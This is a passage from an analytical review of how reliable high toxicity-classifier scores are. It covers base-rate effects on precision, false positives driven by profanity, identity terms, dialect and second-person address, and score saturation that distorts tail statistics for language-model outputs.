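Suppose the band catches 60% of toxic texts and 0.5% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 texts.

| Base rate | Toxic texts in the band | Harmless texts in the band | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 450 | 93% |
| 1% | 600 | 495 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 300 | 498 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 500 | 11% |

The classifier is the same in every row. As the base rate falls, the band contains fewer toxic texts, but the number of harmless ones hardly changes.

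The odds that a text in the band is toxic are the base odds multiplied by t/f, which is 120 here. A precision of 90% therefore requires a base rate of at least about 7%, and most texts in the band are false positives if the base rate is below about 0.8%. The base rate for modern chat models on ordinary prompts may well be below 0.8%. If the average score of 0.0027 in Zhou's pilot were accurate as a base rate, a band with these catch rates would have a precision of about 25%.

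Kumar and colleagues called an account abusive if it had ever posted a comment with a severe toxicity score above 0.9. At each of several thresholds, they sampled 200 real comments from abusive accounts and 200 from other accounts, and two expert raters judged them by Perspective's definition of toxicity. Among comments scoring above 0.8, the raters judged 72% of those from abusive accounts to be toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts.

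This comparison is slightly unfair because the other accounts, by definition, had no comments above 0.9. But only about 12% of the abusive accounts' comments above 0.8 were also above 0.9, and the raters found 79% of those toxic. Excluding them, about 71% of the abusive accounts' comments between 0.8 and 0.9 were toxic, compared with 29% of the other accounts' comments in that range, which is a sixfold difference in odds.

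Random samples of social media posts have much lower base rates than most test datasets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The researchers used the best of several classifiers for each language, nearly always Perspective's identity attack score. About half of all hateful tweets ranked in the top 3.2% by score, which is far better than chance. But that half made up only about 0.15% of all tweets, so fewer than one in 20 tweets in the top 3.2% can have been hateful. Even with a perfect ranking, only 58% of the tweets in the top 0.5% would be hateful.

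Test datasets can hide this problem because their builders often seek out hateful text. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, compared classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of purpose-built test cases, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets.

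The base rate probably explains only part of what Welbl and colleagues saw. In a separate test with tweets as prompts, their strictest data filter cut the average human toxicity rating from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the filtered averages. With the catch rates from the table, if the base rate fell from 10% to 3%, precision would fall from 93% to 79%, which is still far from zero.

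The calculation holds the catch rates fixed, but detoxification can change them. The data filter removes documents with high Perspective scores, so the toxic language that the model still learns is mostly of a kind that Perspective scores low. If the share of toxic texts caught also falls, from 60% to 5%, precision drops to 24%. The output filter has a similar effect. Most texts that pass it have a very low score from the BERT-based classifier, so when Perspective scores one above 0.75, the two scores differ sharply and the text is especially likely to be a false positive. Any method that lowers toxicity by acting on a classifier's scores may also lower the precision of the remaining high scores by more than the change in base rate alone would.

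### What the raters counted as toxic

A text can be a false positive for one attribute and a correct hit for another. In the 2026 Twitter study, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score were offensive but not hateful, meaning they used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. These are errors for hate speech, but many would be correct hits for toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks in general, noting that a test on hate speech measures how closely Perspective tracks hate speech, not how well it measures toxicity. The Twitter figures are therefore weak evidence about the toxicity score. They matter more to someone who wants the highest-scored tweets to contain severe harm, because many of those tweets are swearing instead.

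Raters also disagree with each other, which limits the precision any classifier can reach. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested language models as replacements for Perspective on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Each comment usually had four crowd raters, and it counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic. By that rule, 7.6% were toxic. They also judged single raters against the majority of the other raters on the same comment. A single rater flagged 6% of the non-toxic comments without "you" and 10% of those that used it four or more times. If the overall false-positive rate is at least 6% and the base rate is 7.6%, the precision of a single rater's toxic votes cannot be much above 58%.

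The language models did worse. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% of the comments toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 27% of a smaller sample toxic. Crowd raters labeled under 8% toxic, so precision is at most about 35% for Haiku and 28% for Sonnet.

A stricter cut did not help much. Yue and Vance also asked Haiku to rate each comment in the smaller sample from 0 to 100, and flagged only its highest-rated comments, as many as the crowd called toxic. The agreement with the crowd, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When two labellers flag the same share p of texts, kappa determines the precision:

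precision = 1 − (1 − κ)(1 − p).

With κ = 0.31 and p = 0.075, Haiku's precision is about 36%, so nearly two thirds of the comments it rated highest were false positives according to the crowd's majority. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, with κ = 0.26, has a precision of about 32%. People surely split on some of these comments, and a different panel of four might have judged them toxic, but a text that splits its readers evenly should not score 0.9.

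Precision can be high under other conditions. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a language model to label GitHub conversations for toxicity. Annotators checked 200 conversations that the model had labelled toxic and found that seven were not, which gives a precision of 96.5% (95% confidence interval about 93% to 99%).

The model probably benefited from reading whole conversations instead of single comments. The researchers also tried ToxiShield, a detector built for software discussions, on another sample. Its F1 for toxic conversations was only 0.148, and it often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording without regard to the surrounding discussion. The human check may also have raised the precision figure, because each annotator decided whether the model's label was correct, and people tend to accept a proposed label more often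 than they would have chosen it themselves.

The table sets the main checks side by side.

| Study | Texts | Score and cut | Judged by | Share judged toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation* | GitHub conversations | Language model's toxic label | Annotators who reviewed the label | 96.5% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reddit, abusive accounts | Severe toxicity, 0.9 | Two experts | 79% |
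| Kumar and colleagues | Reddit, few harmless comments | Toxicity, 0.9 | Median of five raters | 51% |
| Yue and Vance | News comments | Haiku's rating, top 7.5% | At least half of the crowd raters | About 36% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reddit, other accounts | Severe toxicity, 0.8 | Two experts | 29% |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Random tweets | Mostly identity attack, top 3.2% | Three annotators | Under 5% (hateful) |
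| Welbl and colleagues | Outputs of strongly detoxified models | Toxicity, 0.75 | Average of at least three raters | Near 0% |

The choice of threshold explains less of the variation in precision than the choice of texts. For abusive Reddit accounts, precision rose from 56% above a severe toxicity score of 0.5 to 68% above 0.7, 72% above 0.8 and 79% above 0.9. Precision rose more slowly than the threshold, going from six points above it at 0.5 to eleven points below it at 0.9. With 200 comments per threshold, chance is unlikely to explain the eleven-point shortfall. The raters also applied the broad definition of toxicity to comments selected for severe toxicity, which should have raised precision. The scores at the top of the range were therefore too high even in a collection rich in abuse.

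### How little of the evidence concerns the top band

Only the Reddit study reports human ratings separately for texts scoring above 0.9, and it does not divide that group further. Welbl and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.75, and the texts above it averaged about 0.85, so many of them must have scored below 0.9. The Twitter and news studies define their cutoffs by the share of texts flagged, which does not show where a score of 0.9 falls. Zhou counts how many of a chat model's outputs score above 0.9 and above 0.95 but reports no human ratings of them.

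There is also little evidence about toxic-bert, the classifier used in both tail-training methods described earlier. Yue and Vance compared Detoxify with crowd raters, but on human-written news comments and with a threshold that flags 7.6% of them. The precision of toxic-bert's top band on text from a language model remains unknown, and the figures for Perspective are at best a rough guide to it.

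Most of what researchers know concerns Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that discussed or used it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. These results may not hold from one year to the next, because Jigsaw often retrained the models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* warns that comparisons based on older scores may have led to inaccurate findings. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind published their study in September 2021, before the multilingual release and the drop in scores of May 2022, so a text that scored 0.9 in their study might have scored quite differently a year later.

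Perspective stopped accepting new users in February 2026, according to Yue and Vance. Once it closes, researchers who repeat the 2021 experiment will need a different classifier.

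## What in a text pushes its score to the top?

When nine in ten raters object to a comment because it humiliates somebody, the training data record the comment and the share of votes, but not the reason. A classifier can therefore learn to use any feature that tends to occur with toxic votes, whether or not the raters objected to that feature. Swear words, slurs and the names of groups are easy to learn, and a single swear word can lift a score above 0.9.

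### How a word becomes evidence

Profanity is common in comments that nearly every rater calls toxic and rare in the rest. Finding such a cue in a text multiplies the odds that the text is toxic, as does a score in the top band. The factor for the cue is the share of toxic texts that contain it divided by the share of harmless texts that do.

About 8% of comments in the Civil Comments dataset are toxic, which gives base odds of 0.087. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, about 100 times higher. A single cue can justify that score only if it is about 100 times as common in toxic texts as in harmless ones. Two independent cues that are each ten times as common in toxic texts can also justify it. In logits, each adds 2.3 to a starting value of −2.4.

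Few features of ordinary writing can sharply raise a toxicity score on their own, but an obscenity can. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) cites an earlier test in which researchers inserted one into the sentence "You are great". The score from an old version of Perspective rose from 0.03 to 0.82, which multiplies the implied odds of toxicity by about 150.

Suppose 95 of every 100 training comments with a certain obscenity are toxic, and the model cannot tell the five friendly ones from the rest. Training then pushes all 100 scores towards 0.95, which makes the five friendly comments false positives in the top band. Because they are few, learning to recognise them would lower the total loss only slightly. On a fan forum, perhaps only 30 in 100 comments with the same word are toxic, but the score will still be close to 0.95.

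Parts of words can become cues in the same way, because models such as BERT split unfamiliar words into pieces. *ToxCCIn* (2021) describes a model that marks the toxic parts of a text. The model gave a toxicity score of 0.979 to the fragment "nt" in the misspelt word "magnificient", perhaps because the same fragment occurs in "ignorant" and "arrogant".

Text from a language model can also contain misleading fragments because many tests stop it after a fixed number of tokens. Welbl and colleagues point out that this can cut the last word short and leave an apparent obscenity, as it would if "assembly" were cut to "ass". The Jigsaw-Gen experiment also limited the length of GPT-2's outputs, so its rewards may contain some errors of this kind.

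### Profanity

The data-labelling company Surge AI tested Perspective on 500 social media posts with harmless swearing and 500 with toxic swearing, all collected by its team of native English speakers. Perspective scored 87% of the toxic posts above 0.9, but also 61% of the harmless ones. The post "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" scored 0.93, while "Holy cow. This album is amazing" scored 0.25.

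Among these profane posts, a score above 0.9 is weak evidence of toxicity, multiplying the odds by only 1.4 (87/61). Surge AI collected equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic posts, and 59% of those scoring above 0.9 are toxic, compared with 50% of the whole sample. If one profane post in ten were toxic, only 14% of those scoring above 0.9 would be toxic.

Surge AI sells human labelling and argues that poor labels cause the problem, so it has an interest in the result. Its staff also chose and judged the posts. The 61% figure may therefore be too high for friendly swearing in general.

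Academic tests mostly agree that swear words raise scores. Piedras and colleagues wrote 250 short texts to probe Perspective's weaknesses, including 25 harmless ones meant to trigger false positives. Of those 25, 18 contained swear words, and Perspective scored all 18 above 0.5. Its average score for the 25 texts was 0.81, so some must have fallen short of the top band. The three researchers, who served as the human raters, gave the same 25 texts an average of 0.05. *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), an entry in a contest to detect offensive tweets, reports a manual check of its classifier's false positives. Swear words appeared in 86 of them, or 28%, so most of the errors had other causes.

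*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a well-known test of hate speech detectors, contains 3,728 short cases, grouped by the ability they test. Perspective correctly classified 98 of 100 non-hateful uses of profanity. This seems to contradict the results above, but *HateCheck* used Perspective's identity attack score, with a cutoff of 0.5, and that score is meant to ignore swearing that attacks no group. The toxicity score could still have been high for the same texts.

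In HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues also tested two BERT models that they had trained on tweets. These models classified 99% and 100% of the profane cases correctly. Their training data labelled tweets that were offensive but not hateful as non-hateful, so swearing alone was poor evidence of hate. BERT can evidently learn from such labels to disregard swear words. Since toxic-bert is also built on BERT, any excessive weight it puts on profanity probably comes from its training data.

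### Identity terms

People who abuse a group usually name it, so the names of frequently abused groups are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. HateCheck tests Perspective's identity attack score on harmless texts that mention such groups or use slurs.

| Harmless text | Example | Share Perspective got right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two" members of the group | 84% |
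| Praise for a group | "I love immigrants" | 54% |
| Reclaimed slur | A speaker applies the slur to themselves with pride | 28% |
| Objection that refers to hate | A demand to stop calling a group disgusting | 18% |
| Objection that quotes hate | A comment that calls a quoted slogan hurtful | 16% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die" | 4% |

Most neutral mentions of a group scored below the cut of 0.5, while texts that combined a group's name with a violent or insulting word nearly always scored above it. One would expect this if each cue adds to the logit and words such as "no" and "stop" subtract too little.

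Other moderation services show the same pattern as Perspective. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial services, including Perspective, with about five million queries. It found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate, and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate. In the most extreme case, Google's Natural Language API labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were.

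*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives toxic-bert's scores for two sentences that differ in one word. "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.90, and the same sentence about a Christian scores 0.68. Changing "Christian" to "Muslim" multiplies the odds by about four and moves a text that already contains a violent cue to the edge of the top band. One pair cannot show how often this happens.

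Detoxification can make identity terms more prominent among the high scores that remain. After Welbl and colleagues trained a model on their most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of its outputs with a Perspective score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Of 50 such outputs they inspected, 32% were false positives, 34% were unclear and 34% were toxic. If those proportions are typical, harmless texts containing the word made up 10% to 20% of all outputs above 0.5, depending on how the unclear ones are counted.

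This is probably because the filtered model seldom produced swearing or open abuse, so weaker cues accounted for a larger share of its high scores. The word alone doesn't show that a high score is wrong, since a third of the inspected texts were toxic and the filtered model still wrote some hostile things about gay people.

### Dialect

African American English differs from standard American English in grammar and vocabulary. For instance, speakers can leave out "is", as in "She at the library studying". Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each variety. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively.

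The higher toxicity average comes from a minority of tweets. The median score for African American English was about 0.05, so the higher-scoring half of the tweets must have averaged at least 0.5. At every threshold between the two extremes, toxic-bert flagged a larger share of the African American English tweets.

Ghimire treats every flag as a false positive, but nobody rated the tweets, and some may have been toxic. The dialect labels also came from a computer model rather than a linguist. The two samples may have differed in content as well. The African American English tweets had an average obscenity score of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, so more frequent swearing could explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would be to score many pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in both dialects.

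Welbl and colleagues compared classifier scores with human ratings of text that a language model wrote in response to tweets. Their untreated model produced at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 for 72% of tweets in African American English and 59% of tweets in what they call White-aligned English. After strict data filtering, these rates fell to 22% and 14%. Human raters found little difference between the dialects, with average ratings at most 0.02 apart both before and after filtering.

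This is modest evidence that the classifier overreacts to the dialect or to what usually accompanies it. It is only modest because each human average comes from just 100 texts, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference proportionally about as large as the difference in scores.

Ghimire blames the rarity of African American English in the training data, which might lead a model to associate unusual language with toxicity. The labels could also be a cause. Earlier research that Ghimire cites found that features of the dialect correlated with toxic labels in several widely used datasets. A model trained on such labels would learn the association even if the dialect were common.

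### Capitals, scanning errors and old language

Harmless text from old books and newspapers can receive some of the highest toxicity scores. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted to filter a large collection of public-domain texts, many of them transcribed by computer from scanned pages. They tried a free classifier based on RoBERTa and found that many of the texts it scored highest were not toxic by the researchers' own standards.

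A passage from Deuteronomy about which meat the Israelites may eat and where they should eat their tithes scored 0.99. Arnett and colleagues suspect the cause is its archaic language, which is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A French account of inscriptions on church bells, mostly in capitals and full of misread characters, scored 0.97. The researchers also found that texts with many capital letters tended to score higher. That makes sense for a classifier trained on web comments, where people use capitals to shout, but capitals are customary in bell inscriptions.

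A newspaper report of a drunken man who attacked his mother with a razor scored 0.99. This is less clearly an error, because the report is graphic and quotes the man's threat to kill her. Arnett and colleagues do not want to remove it because it describes violence without encouraging it. They give another passage, partly about the national census, as an example of oversensitivity to single words. It contains the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army", but nothing hostile.

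These examples were chosen, so they show that harmless text can reach the very top of the range, but not how often it does. The causes of the high scores are also guesses. The bell text combines capitals, scanning errors and a foreign language, any of which might have raised its score. Finding out would require changing one feature at a time and scoring the text again.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance ran that kind of test on second-person address. Insults in online discussions are often aimed at the person being answered, so "you" is more common in toxic comments. *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020) describes a simple toxicity classifier that gave "you" the same weight as some slurs, though these weights were all low.

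Yue and Vance compared seven classifiers and seven large language models with crowd raters on news comments. The table shows how often four labellers flagged comments that most raters considered non-toxic. "You" here includes related words such as "your" and "yourself".

| Labeller | Comments without "you" | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
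| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

When a comment addresses someone, the false-positive rate rises about threefold for Detoxify and 1.7-fold for a single human rater. Some increase is therefore normal, perhaps because such comments are more often borderline. For the other six classifiers, the rate rises at most 2.4-fold, and for some it does not rise.

Yue and Vance then replaced "you" with "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a discussion, and the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28% to 20%. The word itself therefore causes some of Haiku's errors. Inserting "you" into comments that lacked it changed the share that the classifiers flagged by between −0.6 and +2.7 percentage points.

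For toxic-bert and similar classifiers, the word "you" seems to be a weak cue. It can add to the effect of other cues but probably cannot raise a harmless text's score to near 0.9 by itself. The study does not test the top band directly, since its threshold for Detoxify in the table is below 0.6.

Second-person words matter more for language models used as judges, which are likely to take over much of Perspective's work. Even at a stricter threshold that flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, all seven models flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. The effect may depend on the setting, since a second-person word did not raise Haiku's false-positive rate in dialogues between people and chatbots, where polite address is routine.

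### Harm without the cues

Threats and expressions of contempt can be worded in many ways, and many use only words that are common in harmless text, so the classifier has little evidence for raising the score. The audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues measured how often this happens with implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language. One example is a claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin.

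Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic texts in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate, and 55% of those in the human-written Social Bias Inference Corpus. It missed 20.9% on Civil Comments, where the abuse is more explicit. A higher threshold, such as 0.9, would presumably miss more.

On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts. Implicitly hateful texts therefore usually scored higher than harmless ones, but most still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch many of them in a collection made up only of texts like ToxiGen's. In a broader collection, other kinds of text, including friendly profanity, can score higher than they do and keep them out of the top of the score range.

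Piedras and colleagues wrote texts that show how badly that competition can go. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for some of their categories.

| Kind of text | Perspective | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Gaslighting | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Exclusion of a group | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Stereotyping | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Harmless, mostly with swear words | 0.81 | 0.05 |

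The sentence "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" scored 0.36. An offer to keep someone's secret as long as they obey scored 0.12.

Perspective gave 34 of the 250 texts a score above 0.5, and these would be the tail at a risk level α of about 0.14. By the researchers' ratings, only about nine of the 34 were toxic, compared with 72% of the whole collection. A random choice of 34 texts would have contained about 25 toxic ones, so selecting the tail by score was much worse than selecting it at random.

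An ordinary collection of texts would not give such a bad result. Piedras and colleagues wrote theirs to fool Perspective. For each harmful category they wrote 15 texts, keeping each only if it scored below 0.5, and then wrote ten more using what they had learned. They also rated the texts assuming that the writer meant harm and that the context made matters worse. Under these assumptions, "You shouldn't think that way" counts as gaslighting, though many people would see nothing wrong with it. The test shows that the order of the scores can be reversed, but not how often that happens.

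Identity terms sometimes help a classifier detect veiled hate, though they also cause false alarms on sentences such as "I love immigrants". Perspective's identity attack score caught 85% of HateCheck's implicit insults, such as the claim that a group belongs in a zoo. All of these insults name the group they attack, so a classifier that ignored group names would probably miss more of them.

### Does profanity count as toxic?

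Many of these false positives are arguably not errors, because Perspective's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, and swearing is rude. Piedras and colleagues concede that some people may find swear words toxic, and they see no clear way to settle the disagreement.

The rest of the definition weakens the reply, because it describes a comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and praise for an album rarely does that. According to Surge AI, Jigsaw made the same point in its instructions to raters and told them not to label positive profanity as toxic. Perspective API also offers a separate profanity score, but this matters less, since insults have their own score too and clearly count as toxic.

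However, raters may not have followed the instructions. If many marked friendly swearing as toxic anyway, a high score correctly predicts their votes, and the error is in the labels. Surge AI suspects something similar in GoEmotions, another Google dataset. It found ten Reddit comments with strong language that raters had labelled as angry, although most were cheerful or joking. This makes the explanation plausible for Perspective, but it is not evidence about Perspective's own labels.

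For some purposes, it makes sense to flag harmless text that contains profanity or slurs, however raters labeled it. Surge AI accepts that flagging all profanity can make sense on a service for children, or as a first filter before a person decides. A company may also want its customer-service chatbot never to swear. Welbl and colleagues think language models should generally avoid reclaimed slurs, because a model doesn't belong to any of the groups whose members may use them safely.

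The reply fails when the score is used to pick out the worst texts. Even someone who dislikes all swearing can recognise that blackmail is worse than a cheerful obscenity, but Perspective's toxicity score can rank the obscenity higher. The reply also addresses only one cue, profanity. A biblical rule about tithes and the inscription on a church bell are not rude under any reasonable reading of the definition.

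## Can the classifier tell 0.95 from 0.995?

The passage from Deuteronomy and the report of the razor attack both scored 0.99. Very different texts often get almost the same score near the top of the range. This crowding, or saturation, is partly due to the sigmoid that turns logits into scores, because its curve is steepest at a score of 0.5 and flattens towards both ends.

| Score | Logit | Odds that the text is toxic | Score if the logit rises by 1 |
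|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.961 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 0.981 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 to 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.995 | 5.29 | 199 to 1 | 0.998 |

Adding 1 to the logit raises a score of 0.5 by 0.231 but a score of 0.995 by only 0.003. In logits, the step of 0.045 from 0.95 to 0.995 is as large as the step of 0.41 from 0.5 to 0.91.

If the classifier is calibrated, one in 20 texts scored 0.95 would be harmless, compared with one in 200 texts scored 0.995. Whether a real classifier can make that distinction depends on what its training labels contain.

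### What the labels can teach

*Detoxify*, Hanu's model card for the library, reports that at most ten annotators rated each comment in the training data. Ten votes are too few to distinguish a text that 95% of readers would call toxic from one that 99.5% would. All ten annotators would call the first text toxic about 60% of the time, and the second about 95% of the time. A model could still learn the difference from the labels on thousands of similar texts.

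Majority labels, which Unitary used for toxic-bert, distort the top of the range further. Suppose 80% of readers object to one text and 90% to another. With panels of ten, at least six people would object to the first text 96.7% of the time and to the second 99.8% of the time. A perfect model trained on majority labels would therefore give the texts logits of about 3.4 and 6.4. One extra objection among ten readers would raise the logit by about three, nearly the difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.995.

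Training can also make logits larger without any new evidence. For a text labelled 1, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as the logit z grows. If the model can recognise individual training texts, further training keeps raising their logits. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021), a study of image classifiers, argues more generally that cross-entropy widens the gaps between logits and leads to overconfident predictions. How far a logit lies above 5 may therefore depend partly on how long the developers trained the model.

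Rounding can erase the remaining differences between high scores. Many systems run neural networks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory. One common format, bfloat16, has only 26 values from 0.9 to 1, spaced 0.0039 apart, and rounds every score above about 0.998 to 1. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting ties in models that rank search results. For one model with a sigmoid output, the order of tied documents could change a standard ranking measure by 3.9 points out of 100. Computing only the last step in 32-bit arithmetic reduced this to 0.16 points. The same fix should work for a toxicity classifier, with little extra computation.

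### Three texts near the ceiling

Zhou's study of tail shape gives the clearest picture of saturation in text from language models. Zhou had four open chat models each complete 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, once per prompt. Detoxify's original model then scored the completions without the prompts.

Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four, had the most toxic outputs. About 42 scored above 0.9, and about 27 of those scored above 0.95, so nearly twice as many scored above 0.95 as between 0.9 and 0.95.

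Zhou prints three of the completions that scored above 0.995. In one, a fictional character laughs at the idea of live-streaming a murder. In another, a football supporter rants about a run of defeats. The third describes bus or car passengers arguing with a driver and quotes their insults.

| Text | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional threat | 0.9956 | 5.42 |
| Football rant | 0.9951 | 5.31 |
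| Quoted quarrel | 0.9978 | 6.12 |

The three scores are within 0.003 of each other, and all would round to 0.9961 in bfloat16. On the logit scale, the quarrel's score is clearly separated from the other two.

But that spread does not look like a measure of harm. If it were, the quarrel would be more harmful than the murder threat, by six times the margin between the threat and the rant about a football club. Swearing is a simpler explanation. The printed excerpts contain four swear words in the quarrel, three in the threat and two in the rant, and the logits follow the same order. With only three texts, that could be chance, but according to Hanu's model card, Detoxify is likely to class swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone.

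### How saturation distorts the shape of a tail

Zhou wanted to know whether the shape of a model's tail adds information beyond its average score and CVaR. Two models could have the same CVaR at α = 0.1 even if one of them, in rare cases, produced far worse text than the other ever did.

Statisticians usually describe the shape of a tail by choosing a high threshold u and studying only the values above it. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which these values exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. In this distribution, the share of excesses larger than y is

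(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) explains how to read the sign of ξ. A positive value means a heavy tail, in which extreme values remain fairly common. A value of zero means that the tail decays exponentially, and a negative value means that it stops at some maximum.

Toxicity scores have a maximum of 1, so their true tail index cannot be positive. But Zhou's fits to the top 5% of scores gave estimates close to 1 for all four models. The table compares these estimates with the ones Zhou got by converting the scores to logits and fitting the top 1%.

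| Model | Tail index, scores, top 5% | Tail index, logits, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

The value for Mistral-Nemo can't be literally correct. A generalized Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or more has an infinite mean, so the fit implies an infinite CVaR for scores that never exceed 1. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's scores, the index fell to −1.01, which corresponds to scores spread almost evenly between the threshold and the ceiling.

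Zhou attributes these readings to the bounded range of the scores. As the threshold approaches 1, texts with scores near the maximum make up a growing share of the sample, and the fitted curve has to end where those scores do. The estimate then moves towards −1, whatever the shape of the logits' tail.

The sigmoid can also explain the positive readings. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail, so that the share of texts with a logit above z is proportional to e^(−z/β). When the score s is low, it is close to e^z, so the share of texts scoring above s is proportional to s^(−1/β), a heavy tail with ξ = β. Near the ceiling, 1 − s is close to e^(−z), so the share is proportional to (1 − s)^(1/β), which gives ξ = −β. If β is near 1, the same exponential tail produces an index near +1 at low thresholds and near −1 at high ones.

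Zhou's thresholds for the top 5% were low enough for this to apply. In the Qwen pilot, the worst tenth of outputs had an average score of 0.021, so the top 5% must have started at a score of about 0.04 or lower. The tail index of the raw scores therefore seems to measure mainly how spread out the logits are and where the threshold falls.

The generalized Pareto distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for all four models on the logit scale, but failed for three of them on the score scale. The comparison in the table is less clean than it looks, because the threshold changes along with the scale. Mistral-Nemo allows a fairer comparison using the same 1% of its outputs, for which the index was −1.01 for scores and −0.18 for logits.

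### Small samples and single thresholds

Saturation was one of three ways Zhou's data could have produced a false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the prompt. The tail index of the scores rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the index rose only from 0.907 to 0.916.

The pilot had only 100 texts above each threshold. For two samples of n such texts, the standard error of the difference in ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)√(2/n). Here that is about 0.26, barely smaller than the apparent effect of 0.28. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 texts above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. That assumes ξ is near 0, and the requirement grows with (1 + ξ)².

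The choice of threshold created another false result. Zhou compared all pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to have different tail shapes, with a gap of 0.139 and confidence intervals that did not overlap. But Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at nearby thresholds, so Zhou rejected the finding. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models* describes the usual compromise of picking the lowest threshold above which the estimates are stable. A higher threshold leaves fewer texts and makes the estimates noisier.

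After these checks, no pair of models differed reliably in tail shape. The evidence is thin, because only one pair had averages and CVaRs similar enough for the comparison Zhou had planned. That pair's tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 minimum Zhou had set in advance. In simulations, the procedure detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

Zhou also chose the 99th percentile for the main results after seeing the data. With 30,000 prompts, that threshold leaves 300 texts per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's protocol requires. Goodness-of-fit tests are easier to pass with small samples, so the success of the logit fits is weaker evidence than it seems. The study covers one set of prompts and four models, and its procedure has not yet confirmed a genuine difference in real data. A second scorer, which measured each text's improbability under another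 language model, had no ceiling, but the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit the tail of its scores either.

Some kinds of tail fitting can still work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query is to elicit a harmful behaviour, transforms the probabilities, and extends a line through the ten largest to predict what a much larger set of queries would produce. The forecasts are often accurate but sensitive to which queries are sampled.

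### What near-ties do to CVaR

Converting scores to logits keeps the order of the texts, so it cannot change which texts are in the tail. Suppose 40 texts in a batch of 200 score between 0.990 and 0.998, and the rest score lower. At α = 0.1, the tail contains 20 texts, all from this group, and the average gap between neighbours in the group is about 0.0002. The group spans 1.6 in logits. Changing "Christian" to "Muslim" in Ghimire's sentence about a gun moved toxic-bert's logit by 1.4, so one irrelevant word could move a text across most of that range.

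A batch this crowded should be rare when a modern chat model answers ordinary prompts, but it is more plausible with a weaker model or deliberately provocative prompts.

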